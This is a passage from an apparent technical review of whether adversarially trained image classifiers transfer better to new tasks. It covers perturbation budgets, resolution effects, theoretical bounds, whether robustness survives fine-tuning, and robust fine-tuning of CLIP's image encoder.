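Salman and colleagues put the best ε at 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100 and about ten times less for the other datasets. The best value for CIFAR-100 depends on the transfer method. With fixed features, all four architectures do best at ε = 3, while with full-network training, three of the four do best at ε = 1. Anyone using a robust network for a new task therefore needs to choose ε carefully, because the wrong value can lower accuracy by more than the right one would raise it.

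### Shrinking every dataset to 32 by 32 pixels

CIFAR images are 32 by 32 pixels and have to be enlarged to 224 by 224 for a network pretrained on ImageNet. Salman and colleagues suggest that this enlargement explains why networks trained with large perturbation budgets transfer well to CIFAR.

They illustrate the idea with pictures that are black except for one pixel, whose value is 0 in the first class and δ in the second. A standard network can tell the classes apart however small δ is. A robust network has learned to ignore changes smaller than ε, so it may fail to tell them apart if δ is below ε. Tasks that depend on fine differences should therefore need a small ε.

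Enlarging a picture makes such differences bigger. Going from 32 to 224 pixels turns each pixel into a block of 7 by 7. If all 49 copies keep the same value, a difference of 0.5 in one colour value becomes an L2 distance of

$$\sqrt{49}\times 0.5 = 3.5,$$

which is more than a budget of 3. (Smooth interpolation changes the exact figure.) A difference that the robust network might have ignored in a sharp photograph is now too large to ignore.

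The shrinking experiment supports this account. At ε = 3, the robust ResNet-50 beats the standard one on all twelve shrunken datasets. On Caltech-101, it scores 1.5 points lower than the standard model on the original pictures but 22.3 points higher on the shrunken ones. The gains of 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 points on CIFAR-100 are not unusual beside those on the shrunken datasets, so low resolution is enough to explain them.

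The experiment does not show that distance between classes is the reason. Shrinking and then enlarging a picture also blurs it, and standard networks rely more on the fine detail that blurring removes. A standard network pretrained on blurred photographs would have been a useful control, since it might gain as much as a robust one. As Salman and colleagues acknowledge, resolution is only a crude proxy for how fine the relevant differences are.

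Full-network training again removes most of the robust models' advantage. On the shrunken datasets, the robust ResNet-50 with ε = 3 beats the standard one on eight of the twelve tasks, by at most 3.7 points.

### The widest network

Earlier research found that making a network wider tends to hurt transfer. Salman and colleagues found the same for standard networks, but robust ones kept improving with width. With fixed features on CIFAR-100, the standard ResNet-50 gets 57.9%, the double-width version 60.1% and the quadruple-width version 57.7%. The robust versions at ε = 3 get 79.4%, 80.6% and 81.1%.

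However, there seems to be something wrong with the standard quadruple-width network. An L2 change of 0.01, spread evenly over a picture, moves each colour value by less than a hundredth of a level, so training against it should be almost the same as standard training. For the three other architectures, accuracy on CIFAR-100 changes by only −0.7 to +2.1 points. For the quadruple-width network, it jumps from 57.7% to 72.9%, although ImageNet accuracy hardly changes (77.9% and 78.0%). Robustness is unlikely to have caused this jump, and a difference in how the standard version was trained is more plausible.

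Whether training with ε = 0.01 counts as practically standard affects the main results, because the quadruple-width network has the highest fixed-feature score of any robust network on all twelve tasks. If its ε = 0.01 version does count as standard, larger perturbation budgets add 8.2 points on CIFAR-100, 5.6 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on Cars, but less than 0.6 on each of the other nine tasks. In full-network transfer to CIFAR-100, the network gains 3 points from adversarial training, 2.7 of them between no adversarial training and ε = 0.01.

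It is also doubtful that width affects robust and standard networks differently. At ε = 0.01, where networks are nearly standard, accuracy on Food is 65.4% for the ResNet-50, 64.1% at double width and 69.3% at quadruple width, so these networks seem to benefit from great width too.

### Accuracy and robustness as opposing influences

Salman and colleagues propose that accuracy and robustness each improve transfer when the other is held fixed, which would explain how less accurate networks can transfer better.

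To test the first half of the proposal, they trained six other convolutional architectures, from DenseNet-161 down to the small MNASNet, each with ε = 0 and with ε = 3. Among the robust versions, ImageNet accuracy predicted full-network accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.79 among the standard ones. The robust networks did not have the closer fit on every task. On Cars, for example, their R² was 0.79, compared with 0.91 for the standard networks. But more accurate robust networks generally transferred better on all the reported tasks, so this half of the proposal has good support.

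The same results are less favourable to the second half. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all six architectures transferred better with adversarial training at ε = 3 than without it. On Caltech-256, Cars, Flowers and Pets, all six transferred worse with it, as did five of the six on Caltech-101.

Those robust networks also had lower ImageNet accuracy, which could hide a benefit of robustness. Two of the main networks have about equal ImageNet accuracy: the standard ResNet-18 gets 69.8% and the quadruple-width ResNet-50 with ε = 3 gets 69.7%. With fixed features, the robust network is ahead on seven of the twelve tasks, including both CIFAR datasets, but its lead on Food and SUN397 is only half a point. It is behind on the other five, by 5.6 points on Birdsnap and 6.2 on DTD, although the comparison should favour it because it is much larger. At equal accuracy, robustness helps with some tasks and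 hurts with others, and it hurts most where the classes differ in fine detail, such as plumage or texture.

### Few images and short fine-tuning

Pretraining matters most when the new task has few labelled pictures. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) varied the number of pictures from 100 to the full dataset. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with three robust ones, trained at L2 3, L∞ 4/255 and L∞ 8/255, and repeated the smaller experiments with up to 20 random selections of pictures. Their method lies between fixed-feature and full-network transfer. They retrained the last layer, either alone or with the last one, three or nine blocks of three convolutional layers each, and froze the rest of the network.

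Retraining one or three blocks worked best. The table gives accuracies with three, for the standard network and then the one trained at L2 3. The last column is for a network trained on the whole new dataset without any pretraining:

| New task | 100 images (%) | 800 images (%) | 3,200 images (%) | All images (%) | No pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.5 → 51.9 | 74.2 → 78.7 | 83.8 → 87.6 | 95.4 → 95.9 | 94.1 |
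| CIFAR-100 | 8.0 → 8.5 | 27.6 → 33.7 | 51.5 → 56.9 | 78.5 → 79.2 | 79.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 23.5 → 37.9 | 49.2 → 71.2 | 74.3 → 85.6 | 95.3 → 96.0 | 96.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 66.1 → 71.8 | 82.7 → 85.2 | 88.0 → 89.4 | 94.5 → 94.7 | 94.0 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 34.3 → 51.8 | 63.0 → 79.7 | 81.4 → 89.7 | 98.1 → 98.4 | 99.0 |
| MNIST (digits) | 68.7 → 83.8 | 91.8 → 96.1 | 96.4 → 98.1 | 99.2 → 99.4 | 99.7 |

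The robust network's lead over the standard one is largest on house numbers, where it reaches 24.7 points with 400 images. With 1,600 images of house numbers, the robust network gets 77.8%, more than the standard one gets with 3,200. On CIFAR-10, adversarial pretraining helps slightly less than doubling the data, since the robust network gets 78.7% with 800 images and the standard one gets 79.7% with 1,600.

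With all the images, the lead shrinks to less than a point on every task. A network without pretraining then beats both pretrained networks on four of the six tasks, although it had the advantage of training all its weights.

The robust network also learned faster. With 3,200 images, it was ahead on all six tasks after both 11 and 21 passes through the data. This saves time only for someone who downloads a pretrained robust network, because adversarial pretraining takes far more computation than standard pretraining.

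All six datasets consist of pictures no larger than 32 by 32 pixels, which Utrera and colleagues enlarged. The results therefore show how robust pretraining affects transfer to small sets of low-resolution pictures, and the benefit may be much smaller for small sets of sharp ones. Their only transfer dataset of larger photographs was Caltech-101, which they deliberately degraded. When they shrank its pictures to 32 by 32, the robust network scored 83.7% and the standard one 79.1%. When they instead removed the highest frequencies, the robust network scored 85.3% and the standard one 80.7%.

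They give no result for the undegraded pictures, but Salman and colleagues do. Their fully retrained ResNet-50 with ε = 3 gets 91.8% on the original Caltech-101, while the standard network gets 93.4%. On the shrunken version, the ε = 3 network gets 85.9% and the standard network gets 82.2%.

But resolution can't be the only thing that determines the best budget, because CIFAR-100 and the house-number dataset have pictures of the same size and favor different budgets. With 3,200 images, the network trained at L∞ 4/255 does better than the one trained at 8/255 on CIFAR-100, by 55.8% to 51.3%, but on house numbers the larger budget does better, by 84.4% to 81.6%. Utrera and colleagues suggest that CIFAR pictures are more like ImageNet's, so they benefit more from the detail learned from ImageNet, some of which is lost with a large budget.

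In an earlier experiment by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, however, a robust ImageNet network with an L∞ budget of about 5/255 transferred worse to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than a standard one. Utrera and colleagues point out that their best network used an L2 budget. The norm is unlikely to fully explain the difference, since Salman and colleagues found gains on both datasets for L∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The results may also differ because of the training recipe or how much of the network the researchers retrained.

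### Restyled pictures and random noise

If robust networks transfer well because they rely less on texture, other training that discourages texture should also help. Salman and colleagues compared their robust networks with networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet, whose restyled pictures raise shape bias, and the robust networks transferred better on every dataset.

Relying more on shape is therefore not enough for good transfer, but the comparison is somewhat uneven. In Gavrikov and Keuper's collection, a ResNet-50 trained only on restyled pictures gets 60.2% on ImageNet, while many of the robust networks with small budgets get over 73%. By Salman and colleagues' own reasoning, that difference alone should give the robust networks better transfer.

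Utrera and colleagues tested random noise as a substitute for attacks in training. They trained one ResNet-50 on pictures with Gaussian noise limited to an L2 norm of 3 and another against a one-step attack with the same limit. The noise-trained network transferred better than the standard one but less well than the networks trained against one-step and 20-step attacks, and 20 steps were only slightly better than one. Most of the benefit therefore seems to require a deliberate attack, but a single step is nearly enough. The noise-trained network keeps 74.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 60.3% for the one-step network, so it may be better for tasks that depend on fine detail.

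### Object detection and segmentation

Detecting objects, or marking which pixels belong to each one, requires more spatial precision than naming an image's main subject. Systems for these tasks usually start from an ImageNet classifier, called the backbone, and retrain it. Salman and colleagues tried robust ResNet-50 backbones for detecting objects on PASCAL VOC and COCO, and for marking their pixels on COCO. They scored the systems by average precision, which rewards finding all the objects, locating them accurately and raising few false alarms. The best robust backbone beat the standard one in all three tests.

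Selection affects these comparisons as well. On VOC, twelve robust backbones were compared with one standard backbone. On COCO, Salman and colleagues first tried every budget with a short training schedule and gave only the best three the full schedule. The standard backbone also came from a different release of ResNet-50 than the one the detection software had been tuned for. The robust backbones still scored higher than the software's published baselines on two tasks, but on COCO detection the baseline scored 0.07 points higher.

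Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, retrained four of the same robust ResNet-50s, with budgets of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5, for object detection on COCO and for labelling every pixel in ADE20K, a dataset of scenes. On undamaged images, networks with larger budgets did worse on both datasets. This agrees with the classification results on sharp photographs, where small budgets also did best. It doesn't contradict the earlier result, because comparing robust backbones with each other can't show whether the best of them beats a standard one.

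*On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) recommends robust backbones for a different use, as a starting point for detectors that must themselves withstand attacks.

### Medical images, transformers and self-supervised pretraining

Medical imaging seems a good use for robust features because labelled scans are scarce, but diagnosis often depends on fine texture. The nearest evidence comes from *A Data-Efficient Deep Learning Framework for Segmentation and Classification of Histopathology Images* (2022), which compared starting weights for networks that analyse microscope images of tissue. The best score was 0.846 with ordinary ImageNet weights and 0.843 with AdvProp weights. This negligible difference is only weak evidence that robust pretraining brings no large gain on such images, because AdvProp gives networks much less robustness than conventional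 adversarial training.

*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) found that adversarial training directly on medical images slightly lowers accuracy on unaltered scans, much as it does on ImageNet. This drop is on the training task, so it does not tell us how well the features would transfer to another task.

The transfer gains described so far all come from convolutional networks. Yamada and Otani tested a standard Swin Transformer but left adversarially trained ones to future work. The large gains of robust transformers on renditions do not guarantee good transfer. A robust ResNet-50 also does well on renditions, but at ε = 3 it does worse than a standard one on most sharp photographs.

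Self-supervised pretraining, which learns from unlabeled pictures, is an alternative source of general features. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared how much accuracy several self-supervised and supervised ResNets lose under attack after transfer. A network that loses little accuracy under attack can still be less accurate on ordinary pictures, so this comparison does not show which kind of pretraining gives better features for new tasks.

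## Why robust features transfer, and when they do not

Robust pretraining helps most when the new pictures are small or blurry, and at the usual budget it often hurts on sharp photographs. A good explanation has to cover both results. A fine-tuned network can be very accurate on its new task even after losing all its original resistance to attack, so claims about accuracy and claims about robustness need separate evidence.

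### Recovering a picture from its features

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) treat adversarial training as a way to build an assumption about good features into a network. People classify a picture the same way when its pixels change slightly, so a network that has to ignore the same changes should lean towards the kind of features that people use.

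They tested this by trying to reconstruct pictures from features. Write $R(x)$ for the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, which are the features that a new linear classifier would use in fixed-feature transfer. Starting from a source picture $x_1$, gradient descent looks for a change that gives it the features of a target picture $x_2$:

$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_{\delta}\,\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2.$$

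With a standard ResNet-50, the resulting image has nearly the same features as the target but still looks like the source, whereas with an L2-robust ResNet-50 it looks like the target. The same happened with the robust network when the targets were structured random patterns or came from classes it had never seen. When Engstrom and colleagues limited the size of δ, the change made to the source image, the robust network's features came close to the target's only when the limit was much larger than the training budget. Adversarial training therefore affects the features well beyond the small neighbourhoods it covers directly.

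The experiment shows that pictures with similar robust features look broadly similar, so the features must contain much of a picture's visible content. It does not show that the features are useful for a new task, because transfer requires the relevant information to be in a form that a simple classifier can use. For example, a picture can be recovered exactly from its raw pixel values, but a linear classifier trained on them is poor at recognising objects.

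The reconstructions are also approximate, matching the target's main features but not every detail. The missing details may be what distinguishes two bird species. This fits the transfer results, where the robust ResNet-50 with an L2 budget of 3 did far worse than the standard one on bird species.

### A model with many source tasks

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, prove that adversarial training can improve transfer in a simple linear model. The model has $T$ source tasks, each with two classes, $y=\pm1$. In task $t$ an input is

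$$x = y\,Ba_t + \eta.$$

Here η is noise, $a_t$ is a short list of $r$ numbers specific to the task, and $B$ is a matrix that maps those numbers into a $p$-dimensional space, with $p$ much larger than $r$. All the tasks, including the new one, share $B$. Learning good features means finding the few directions spanned by the columns of $B$.

The method first fits a linear classifier $\beta_t$ of length at most 1 to each source task. It then extracts the $r$ main directions from all the classifiers together, and finally fits the new task using only those directions. An L2 attack changes the fitting step in a way that is easy to work out:

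1. Let $\hat m_t$ be the average of $yx$ over the examples of task $t$. Without an attack, the best $\beta_t$ points along $\hat m_t$ and has length 1.
2. The worst perturbation of size ε lowers every example's score by $\varepsilon\|\beta_t\|_2$. Training therefore minimises $-\langle\beta_t,\hat m_t\rangle+\varepsilon\|\beta_t\|_2$.
3. If $\hat m_t$ is longer than ε, the best classifier is the same as before. If it is shorter, the best classifier is zero, and the task drops out.

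Suppose, for example, that easy tasks have a signal of length 10 and hard tasks a signal of length 1, and that sampling noise adds an error of length 0.5 at right angles to each. The classifiers for the easy tasks then point about 3 degrees away from the true direction, and those for the hard tasks about 27 degrees. Setting ε = 5 removes the hard tasks and leaves only the accurate directions.

The gain from adversarial training depends on this mixture of easy and hard tasks. Deng and colleagues show that if all tasks have signals of similar strength, ordinary training is already close to the best possible method, so adversarial training has little to add. The derivation also suggests that discarding the tasks with weak signals would produce the same gain without attacks.

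In the model, the L∞ training penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which sets a weight to zero wherever the average signal is smaller than ε. This removes noise if the label depends on only a few coordinates. A term in the error bound that grows with $p$ under ordinary training then grows with $s^2$ instead, where $s$ is roughly the number of relevant coordinates. For a picture with 150,528 colour values, $s^2$ is smaller than $p$ only if $s$ is below about 390, ignoring constants and logarithms. Most objects in photographs cover far more pixels than that. Deng and colleagues argue that images become sparse after a suitable transformation, but the usual attack budget applies to pixels, not to transformed coordinates.

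Their experiments used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, with an L2 budget of 1 for the robust version. In one condition they kept only a tenth of ImageNet. In another, they added the remaining pictures with labels guessed by a network trained on that tenth:

| Pretraining data | CIFAR-10, standard → robust | CIFAR-100, standard → robust |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of ImageNet | 73.0% → 82.8% | 51.0% → 62.6% |
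| The same 10%, plus the rest with guessed labels | 78.8% → 87.8% | 58.4% → 69.5% |

Adversarial training adds 9 to 12 points in each case, so it provides a benefit beyond that of more data. But the experiments do not test the proposed cause. Both conditions have about the same mixture of easy and hard classes, and both new tasks use tiny images, where other explanations also predict a gain. A better test would vary the difficulty of the source classes and check whether the gain disappears when they are all equally hard.

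### Regularization as the cause

In *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that adversarial training helps transfer because it regularizes the features. Regularization restricts what a network can learn, for instance by penalising large weights. They also argue that robustness itself is neither necessary nor sufficient for better transfer.

One argument against robustness improving transfer starts from the idea that real images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. Accuracy on the old and new tasks depends only on how the network behaves on that surface, but an attack can move an image off it. Two networks could therefore agree on every real image, and so transfer equally well, even if only one resists attacks.

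For regularization, they prove a bound on how much worse a network does on the new task than on the old one. Let $f$ be the trained feature extractor, $g_S$ its original final layer, and $\ell_S$ and $\ell_T$ the losses on the source and target tasks. If $\mathcal F$ is the set of extractors that the training method could produce, then

$$\inf_g \ell_T(g\circ f)-\ell_S(g_S\circ f)\;\le\;\sup_{f'\in\mathcal F}\Big|\inf_g \ell_S(g\circ f')-\inf_g \ell_T(g\circ f')\Big|.$$

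The bound holds because $f$ belongs to $\mathcal F$, so its gap between the two tasks cannot exceed the largest gap in $\mathcal F$. Stronger regularization makes $\mathcal F$ smaller, so the largest gap cannot grow.

A smaller gap need not mean better performance on the new task. Suppose that the right answer is always the point (1, 0) on the source task and (0.8, 0.6) on the target task, that the loss is the distance from the right answer, and that regularization limits the length of the network's answer to $c$. Without any fine-tuning, the losses are:

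| Limit $c$ | Source loss | Target loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The gap between the source and target losses falls to zero while the target loss rises. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that good performance on the new task needs a small source loss as well as a small gap.

Their main experimental measure has the same weakness. It subtracts source accuracy from target accuracy, then subtracts the same difference for a standard network. The robust ResNet-50 with an L2 budget of 3 would score about +6 on the Food dataset, because it is 13 points less accurate than the standard network on ImageNet but only 6.6 points less accurate on Food. Someone who wants to classify food would still prefer the standard network.

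With that measure, Xu and colleagues tested fixed-feature transfer from CIFAR-10 to house numbers and from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, mostly with ResNet-18s. Their clearest counterexample came from controlling the size of the final layer's weights during pretraining. Larger final weights went with better relative transfer and less resistance to attack, with a correlation of about −0.9. They reason that large final weights let the features stay small, so the features count as more strongly regularized, but the final layer amplifies any disturbance in them.

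It is not obvious why small features should transfer better. Dividing all the features by ten does not change what an unrestricted linear classifier can learn from them, because it can multiply its weights by ten. The training must also have changed what the features represent, or made the new layer easier to fit in the 40 passes it received.

Other results support the claim that robustness is unnecessary. Xu and colleagues pretrained networks on ImageNet pictures that they had blurred, or shrunk and enlarged again. Relative transfer to CIFAR-10 improved, although resistance to attack fell. These networks are close to the control that Salman and colleagues' shrinking experiment lacked, and they suggest that training on blurry pictures is enough to improve standard networks' performance on CIFAR. Most of the methods that Xu and colleagues tried could also beat standard pretraining in absolute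 accuracy, and some beat adversarial pretraining.

The blurring results are weaker evidence about regularization, because Xu and colleagues chose blurring for a reason specific to that pair of datasets, the low resolution of CIFAR pictures. Rotation and translation test the theory better. Both violate its conditions for an augmentation to act as regularization, and neither had a clear effect on transfer.

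The theory applies to adversarial training because this training penalises steep slopes in the network. A network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, is exactly linear within small regions of the input space. Inside such a region, penalising the largest change an attack can cause is the same as penalising the network's steepest slope. The equivalence is exact only for perturbations too small to switch any unit on or off, but earlier experiments by Kevin Roth and colleagues found that it holds approximately for much larger ones.

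### Bounds for nearby distributions

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, try to derive good performance on shifted pictures directly from robustness. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution.) They measure the size of a shift by the Wasserstein distance. To compute it, imagine pairing every picture in one collection with a picture in the other so that the total change needed to turn each into its partner is as small as possible. For distributions $P$ and $Q$,

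$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim\pi}\|u-v\|_p^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where π ranges over all the ways of pairing pictures from $P$ with pictures from $Q$. $W_2$ is the root-mean-square L2 change under the best pairing. $W_\infty$ is the largest L∞ change that any picture needs. If a second collection copies the first with every colour value raised by two levels, $W_\infty$ is at most 2/255 and $W_2$ at most about 3.

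The link with robustness is short. If the new distribution lies within $W_\infty$ distance $r$ of the training distribution, each new picture is an ordinary picture plus a perturbation of size at most $r$. A network whose loss barely changes under such perturbations should do nearly as well on the new pictures. More precisely, suppose that perturbations of up to $2r$ change the loss on the training pictures by at most $\epsilon$ on average. Then, with probability at least $1-\theta$, the loss on any such distribution differs from the training loss by at most

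$$\epsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{(2d_0)^{2D/r^2+1}\log 2+2\log(1/\theta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training pictures, $d_0$ the number of values in each, $M$ the largest possible loss, and $D$ the largest L1 distance between two pictures.

The theorem gives a reason to expect robustness to help with small shifts, but its bound is too loose to be useful for ImageNet. With $2r$ = 4/255 and $D$ in the tens of thousands, the exponent is in the hundreds of millions or more, which makes the bound many orders of magnitude larger than the worst possible loss. Even with an exponent of only 1, the second term would be about $0.4M$.

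Sketches are in any case too far from photographs. Yi and colleagues exclude ImageNet-R because most pixels differ between a photograph and a cartoon, and the same reasoning applies to ImageNet-Sketch. The distance can be roughly bounded, because $W_2$ is at least the L2 distance between the average images of the two collections. Black-on-white sketches are much brighter on average than photographs. If the difference were only 0.1 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, the distance would be at least 39, or 13 times the usual L2 budget. A more realistic difference of 0.4 gives a lower bound of 155.

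On natural shifts, robust models stay on the standard trend on ImageNetV2, probably the closest of the four test sets to ImageNet, and score far above that trend on renditions and sketches, where this theory does not apply. This pattern is nearly the opposite of what the theory would suggest, so something other than distance in pixel values, such as the models' greater reliance on shape, has to explain the gains.

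Synthetic corruptions fit the theory better because each corrupted picture has an original. With a ResNet-34, L∞ adversarial training raised average accuracy under the strongest CIFAR-10 corruptions from 57.8% to 73.8%, but lowered accuracy in fog from 67.0% to 41.0% and at reduced contrast from 36.8% to 16.1%. On ImageNet-C, L2 training raised average accuracy from 15.0% to 36.3%, though the standard network's score looks suspiciously low. That score is only a fifth of the network's clean accuracy, whereas the standard ResNet-50 in the 2020 collection keeps over half of its clean accuracy under a similar range of corruptions.

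Domain-generalization benchmarks could test robust pretraining on larger changes of style. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, and Office-Home contains 65 classes of everyday objects in four styles similar to those in PACS. A researcher fine-tunes a network on all but one style and tests it on the one left out. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Yi and colleagues ran such a test, and there seem to be few published results for networks that start from Lp-robust weights. It is therefore unclear whether the robust models' advantage on ImageNet-Sketch would survive fine-tuning on photographs and paintings of new classes.

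### Whether robustness survives fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning optimizes only for accuracy on the new task, so it does nothing to preserve the robustness of the starting weights. Yi and colleagues prove that robust pretraining limits the loss on shifted versions of the new data, but their result applies only before fine-tuning. Their bound also adds $2M$ times the total variation distance between the pretraining data and the new data, where $M$ is the largest possible loss. This distance is close to 1 when one can nearly always tell which dataset a picture came from, as with enlarged CIFAR pictures and ImageNet photographs, and the bound is then about twice the largest possible loss.

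Their experiments measured what remained afterwards. They fine-tuned ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its corrupted version:

| Starting weights | Ordinary fine-tuning | L2 adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.7% | 71.9% |
| L2-robust | 70.6% | 73.7% |
| L∞-robust | 70.7% | 73.9% |

Only about one point of the benefit of robust pretraining remains after ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuning method matters more than the pretraining. L∞ adversarial fine-tuning reaches 73.9% even from standard weights.

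Yamada and Otani studied the same question on COCO and ADE20K. They measured the percentage of its clean score that a system loses under 15 kinds of corruption. In their main experiments, the robust backbones were robust to corruptions, not to Lp attacks. One ResNet-50 had trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, and another with ANT, which adds noise to the training pictures. A standard Swin-T, a transformer of similar size, served as a comparison. With frozen backbones the losses were as follows, for COCO and then ADE20K:

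| Backbone | Noise (%) | Blur (%) | Digital (%) | Weather (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 36.1 / 49.0 | 44.0 / 29.4 | 21.2 / 17.0 | 17.6 / 25.7 |
| ANT | 21.9 / 17.8 | 39.3 / 23.4 | 17.7 / 13.0 | 16.2 / 25.6 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 16.4 / 20.1 | 29.3 / 19.5 | 15.5 / 13.0 | 11.3 / 19.1 |
| Standard Swin-T | 18.0 / 13.6 | 38.2 / 23.5 | 17.9 / 16.4 | 10.1 / 14.3 |

Robustness to corruptions clearly carries over when the backbone stays frozen. When Yamada and Otani retrained all the weights, both robust ResNets still lost less performance than the standard one on these two tasks, but Swin-T lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the standard ResNet-50 was the most robust model. Yamada and Otani suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite robustness stored in the weights but not robustness that comes from the architecture.

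Yamada and Otani's only Lp-robust models were four L2-robust ResNet-50s, which they retrained fully. The network with the smallest budget lost the least accuracy on ImageNet-C but lost the most after fine-tuning on COCO and ADE20K. They conclude that adversarial pretraining does not help robustness to transfer. However, networks with larger budgets lost a smaller share of their scores after fine-tuning, which could mean that some robustness survived. Their clean scores were also lower, so a smaller percentage loss need not mean better results on corrupted images.

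Another of their experiments shows that a percentage loss can mislead. They fine-tuned a corruption-robust ResNet-50 on COCO with and without PRIME, a method that corrupts the training pictures. PRIME reduced the loss from 22.3% to 21.2%, but it also lowered average precision on corrupted pictures from 28.3 to 24.8. On ADE20K, however, PRIME raised the score on corrupted pictures from 28.6 to 30.6 without lowering the clean score.

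All these tests used corruptions rather than attacks, so they do not show whether resistance to worst-case changes survives fine-tuning. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) attacked networks throughout fine-tuning, covering 231 models and seven fine-tuning methods. Accuracy under attack first rose along with clean accuracy, then declined as fine-tuning continued. The early rise is expected because a new final layer starts with near-chance accuracy. The later decline suggests that stopping early would keep more robustness.

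In the same experiments, methods that adjusted information-rich inner layers, such as the attention layers of a transformer, gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than retraining all layers or only the last one. Accuracy on natural shifts closely followed clean accuracy and showed no such trade-off.

Researchers have mostly tried to preserve resistance to attack by changing the fine-tuning. Ali Shafahi and colleagues borrowed techniques from lifelong learning, which aims to preserve old abilities while a network learns new ones. Alvin Chan and colleagues trained the new network to match a robust network's gradients with respect to the input. The most direct method is adversarial training on the new task. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports that this often works poorly when training starts from standard weights, even if the allowed perturbations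 are small. The network starts to adapt to the new task only late in training, and in some cases it ends up little better than guessing. The paper proposes addressing this by varying the perturbation limit, ε, on a schedule during fine-tuning.

Adversarial fine-tuning may also require too much computation for very large networks. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?* (2025) leaves the pretrained network unchanged and trains a robust auto-encoder, a smaller network that processes each picture before the large one receives it. This improved resistance to attack on the new tasks, so a network pretrained without adversarial training can still gain some robustness later.

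## Adversarially trained image-text models

CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, can classify pictures for a new task with no fine-tuning at all. It consists of an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$, two networks that turn a picture and a piece of text into feature lists of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, so that each picture's features would match its own caption better than other captions. To classify a picture $x$, a user writes a sentence $t_k$ for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and picks the class whose sentence matches best:

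$$\hat y=\arg\max_k\,\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big).$$

The cosine is 1 if the two feature lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. This procedure is usually called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the new task.

CLIP is very good at classifying renditions without adversarial training. Its ViT-L/14 version, a large vision transformer, is about as accurate as a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at 75.5%, but it gets 87.8% on ImageNet-R, where the ResNet-50 gets 35.4%.

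Much of this lead comes from renditions in the web data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) compared a CLIP model trained only on natural photographs with one trained on 200 million unfiltered web pictures. Their effective robustness ρ was similar on natural photographs, but on renditions it was much lower for the photographs-only model. The amount of data seems to matter less. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023), going from 10 million to 100 million web pictures hardly changed the trend on ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-Sketch. Adversarial training may therefore add less to an image-text model than to a classifier trained almost entirely on photographs.

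### Making the image encoder robust

The three main methods all leave the text encoder fixed and train the image encoder on perturbed pictures. TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), from *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022), treats CLIP as an ImageNet classifier and applies ordinary adversarial training to it:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_i\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x_i+\delta),\,\psi(t_{y_i}))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(x_i+\delta),\,\psi(t_k))}}.$$

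The paper reports that accuracy under attack rose by over 31 points on average across ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets. However, the sum over $k$ covers only the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust CLIP* that training can therefore distort how pictures match the names of other classes.

Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses neither labels nor text. It keeps the features of a perturbed picture close to those that the original encoder $\phi_0$ gives the unperturbed one:

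$$\min_{\phi}\sum_i\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(x_i+\delta)-\phi_0(x_i)\big\|_2^2.$$

Since δ = 0 is a permitted perturbation, a small loss also keeps the features of ordinary pictures in place. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the match with any sentence $t$ then changes little:

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_0(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_0(x)\|_2}.$$

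For example, if the original feature vector has length 10 and moves by 0.5, no cosine changes by more than 0.1. This bound holds for every class name, but only for pictures whose features have stayed close to the originals. FARE enforces that closeness on ImageNet photographs, not on sketches or satellite pictures. FARE's fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet and used about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training.

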